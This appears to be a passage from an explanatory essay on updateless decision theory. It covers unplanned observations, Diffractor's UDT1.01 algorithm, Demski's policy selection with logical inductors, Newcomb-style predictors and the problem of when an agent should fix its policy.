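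Nesov was puzzled by the contrast between reading a display and knowing something by reasoning. If you had proved that Q was even, you would presumably tell Omega to write "even". One commenter replied that a brain is only another imperfect calculator, and that if your counterpart's brain had reached a different answer, you would want the sheet in that branch to match it. Another replaced the formula with a coin in a sealed box and the calculator with a scanner, and Nesov agreed that this version was the same in all relevant respects. It therefore seems to matter only whether the evidence would have been different in the other branch, not whether the fact is mathematical. The display would have been different, but a proof that both of you had worked out correctly would be the same, so you could safely rely on the proof for both sheets.

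### A reading that isn't on the list

The calculator could display only two answers, and you knew what both meant. Suppose instead the agent in the running example runs its test and the machine prints "C". The agent never thought of "C", so its policy has no entry for it.

A policy can have an entry for "anything else". Suppose the agent gives a 10% chance, in either world, to some reading it can't describe in advance. The other 90% of the time, following the test works as before and contributes 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the entry for anything else is "do a", it adds 0.1 × 60 = 6, for a total of 87. If the entry is "think about it, then do what seems best", and the agent expects to choose correctly 80% of the time, it adds 0.1 × 80 = 8, for a total of 89. The agent can put a value on a surprise without knowing what it would be, as long as it can estimate how well it would respond.

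This entry leaves the decision to the agent's later thinking. If that thinking updates, the agent will pay Omega if it planned for the offer, but refuse if the offer is a variation it didn't plan for. An agent that wants to be updateless about surprises has to decide how it should think later without knowing what it will be thinking about.

Diffractor addresses this problem in *UDT1.01*, a 2024 series on adapting updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. The series defines an observation as any data that can affect what the agent does. An observation is plannable if the agent could decide in advance how to react to it, and unplanned if the agent couldn't or didn't. The reading "A" is plannable and "C" was unplanned, but the series is mainly about unplanned information that the agent produces itself.

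To choose a policy, an agent has to estimate things like the chance of rain if it steps outside, how it usually treats secrets, or how its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. If these estimates had come out differently, the agent would have acted differently, so they count as observations. But the policy doesn't specify how to respond to them, because the agent needed them to write the policy. Even a UDT 1.1 agent, which chooses its whole policy at once, responds to the results of its own calculations in ways it didn't plan.

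The agent could try to add the results of its calculations to the table. It would need an entry for finding that an act raises its utility by 0.03, another for finding that the act lowers it by 0.02, and so on. To fill in the entry for 0.03, it would have to estimate how its choice in that case affects what happens in the case where it finds −0.02. That takes more calculation, which produces new numbers that aren't in the bigger table either.

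This changes the role of experiments. Diffractor points out that to find a policy that matches acts to results, an agent must also match its choice of policy to the facts about how well each policy would do. Learning those facts may take experimenting. An agent that knows how accurate its test is can write "do b after 'B'" into its policy, but if it doesn't know how its choices affect the world, it has to learn something before it has a policy worth following.

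### Thinking without regretting it

Since no agent can plan for everything, Diffractor sets a more modest goal: an agent's use of unplanned information shouldn't leave it worse off than if it had committed in advance to an act that depends only on plannable information. An updateful agent fails this test in the two-sided mugging, where it would pay to avoid seeing the coin. Thinking can also leave an agent worse off than if it had committed in advance and then not thought.

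The formal model has a finite set of observations and a finite set of actions. After each sequence of observations, the agent has a state of belief that includes its estimates of expected utilities, its guesses about its own policy, and its opinions about how an action in one place would affect probabilities in another. The agent can plan ahead for the observations but not for the states of belief, so it assigns an algorithm, rather than an action, to each sequence of observations. The algorithm takes the current state of belief as input and chooses the action. An earlier version of the agent can't predict those beliefs, so the later choice looks random to it.

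The algorithm UDT1.01 improves the agent's policy in small steps. After a given sequence of observations, it uses the agent's current estimates to work out how slightly raising the probability of each action would change overall expected utility, including any effects on branches the agent isn't in. It then shifts a little probability towards the best action. This lets an agent learn about its situation and still pay Omega, because the estimate for paying includes the $10,000 the agent would receive after tails.

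Diffractor's result is that, for any assignment of algorithms and any sequence of observations, adding a small amount of UDT1.01 to what the agent does after those observations is at least as good as adding the same amount of any other algorithm. If that is true whatever the agent already does, it has a reason to keep adding more UDT1.01.

The result has several limits. The model contains no objective fact about how the environment responds to the agent, so the comparison depends on the agent's own estimates, and an agent with bad estimates could follow UDT1.01 and do badly. Diffractor describes the proof's assumptions as worryingly strong. The algorithm also doesn't work if the agent's beliefs come directly from a logical inductor, the best-known method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, even though such beliefs motivated the project.

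A guarantee about small changes can also leave the agent a long way from the best policy. In the running example, let t be the probability that the agent runs the test and s the probability that it does b after "B". It does a if it skips the test or the reading is "A". Its expected utility is then

60 + t × (30s − 5).

If t and s are both zero, no small change at a single point helps, so the agent can get stuck at 60, just as a UDT 1.0 agent can. Starting with a 1% chance of testing doesn't solve this, because at first expected utility falls by 5 per unit of t and rises by only 0.3 per unit of s. An agent that followed those slopes would soon stop testing. Something has to keep the chance of testing at 1% until s is above 1/6.

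### Letting an early stage choose

Demski's earlier proposal, policy selection, does use a logical inductor, an algorithm that works like a market. Traders bet on mathematical statements, each statement's price serves as its probability, and the prices become more sensible the longer the market runs. If a distant digit of pi is too hard to predict, the inductor learns to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. It also learns to treat its later probabilities as more reliable than its present ones.

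Demski's agent has time to run the inductor for n steps, but it chooses a policy much earlier, after f(n) steps, using the probabilities it has by then, instead of waiting until the end and taking the act that looks best. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's final state, after all n steps, as input and outputs an act. The agent can therefore decide how to use the answer to a hard question before it knows the answer.

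In the bet on the millionth digit, the early stage would choose "do a if the later stage finds an even digit, and b if it finds an odd one". If Omega's offer depends on a digit that is too hard for the early stage to calculate, the early stage would choose "pay, whatever the later stage finds". The early stage makes both choices without knowing the digit, but calculating it later is valuable only in the bet, because the result doesn't affect whether the agent pays Omega.

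Policy selection also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can think for longer than the predictor can. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave behind $1,000 in the open. The agent has time to calculate what the predictor did, and once it knows, taking the $1,000 looks better whatever is in the box. The predictor can foresee this without much thought, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. But if the agent settles its policy at a stage that the predictor can reproduce, it chooses to leave the $1,000 behind whatever it later calculates. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so the agent gets $1,000,000.

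The selector itself has to run experiments. Someone who wrongly believes that taking a $10 note would be a disaster will always take $5 instead, and so will never find out that the belief is wrong. Demski's agent faces a long series of decision problems and occasionally tries a policy it wouldn't otherwise choose, so that its beliefs about the alternatives become accurate.

This fails if the world treats experiments differently from ordinary choices. In Demski's example, a troll blows up a bridge only if the agent is crossing it as an experiment. An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous crosses only to experiment, so it gets blown up every time, and each explosion confirms its belief. Demski thinks the agent would eventually refuse to cross even if it began with the right belief. Suppose it could prove that crossing is bad. It would then cross only as an experiment, the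 troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would be bad. By Löb's theorem, a result about what a system can prove about its own proofs, the agent can then prove that crossing is bad without that assumption. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and one commenter didn't believe it.

### When should the agent choose?

How well policy selection works depends heavily on f(n). Suppose an agent has a day to think. It will have a chance to run the test from the running example, and Omega will make an offer based on a digit that takes ten hours to calculate.

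After one second, the agent's probabilities are close to arbitrary. It hasn't learned that its later estimates will be better, so it may choose a policy that ignores them, including its later estimate of the test's accuracy. It would then skip the test and get 60 instead of 85. After an hour, it trusts its later estimates but still can't predict the digit, so it chooses a policy of running the test and paying Omega. After eleven hours, it knows the digit. If the digit is odd, it chooses a policy of refusing, and over many such offers it earns less than it would have by paying.

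If the digit took only a minute to calculate, choosing after an hour would already be too late. Demski accepts this trade-off. To pay in muggings that depend on easier calculations, the agent has to choose earlier, when it still takes stranger possibilities seriously. He calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to set f(n), which someone would have to set carefully in practice. One commenter wrote that an AI that chooses too early may give control to beings we don't think exist, while one that chooses too late may miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does.

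Another commenter asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide how to respond as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging. He also doubted that information divides neatly into the kind to ignore and the kind to use. The agent needs to know how to react to each piece of information, which is why he has it choose a policy.

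A third suggestion was to add another layer, with a very early stage deciding how to use the early stage, which would then decide how to use the final one. According to one reply, this protects better against learning something too soon, but it also gives more influence to the earliest and silliest stage. The reply's broader point was that no general method can avoid both dangers. To know which information to take in before choosing, the agent must either have already thought about it, and so learned too much, or have been lucky with its prior.

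*UDT1.01* avoids having to pick one moment because its agent keeps thinking about what to do after every observation, whereas Demski's is stuck with the policy that its early stage chose unless that policy provides for something better. But the *UDT1.01* agent's estimates must still give weight to the branches it isn't in. If it calculates Omega's digit and then estimates that it could have gained nothing from an even digit, it will refuse to pay, however carefully it counts effects on other branches.
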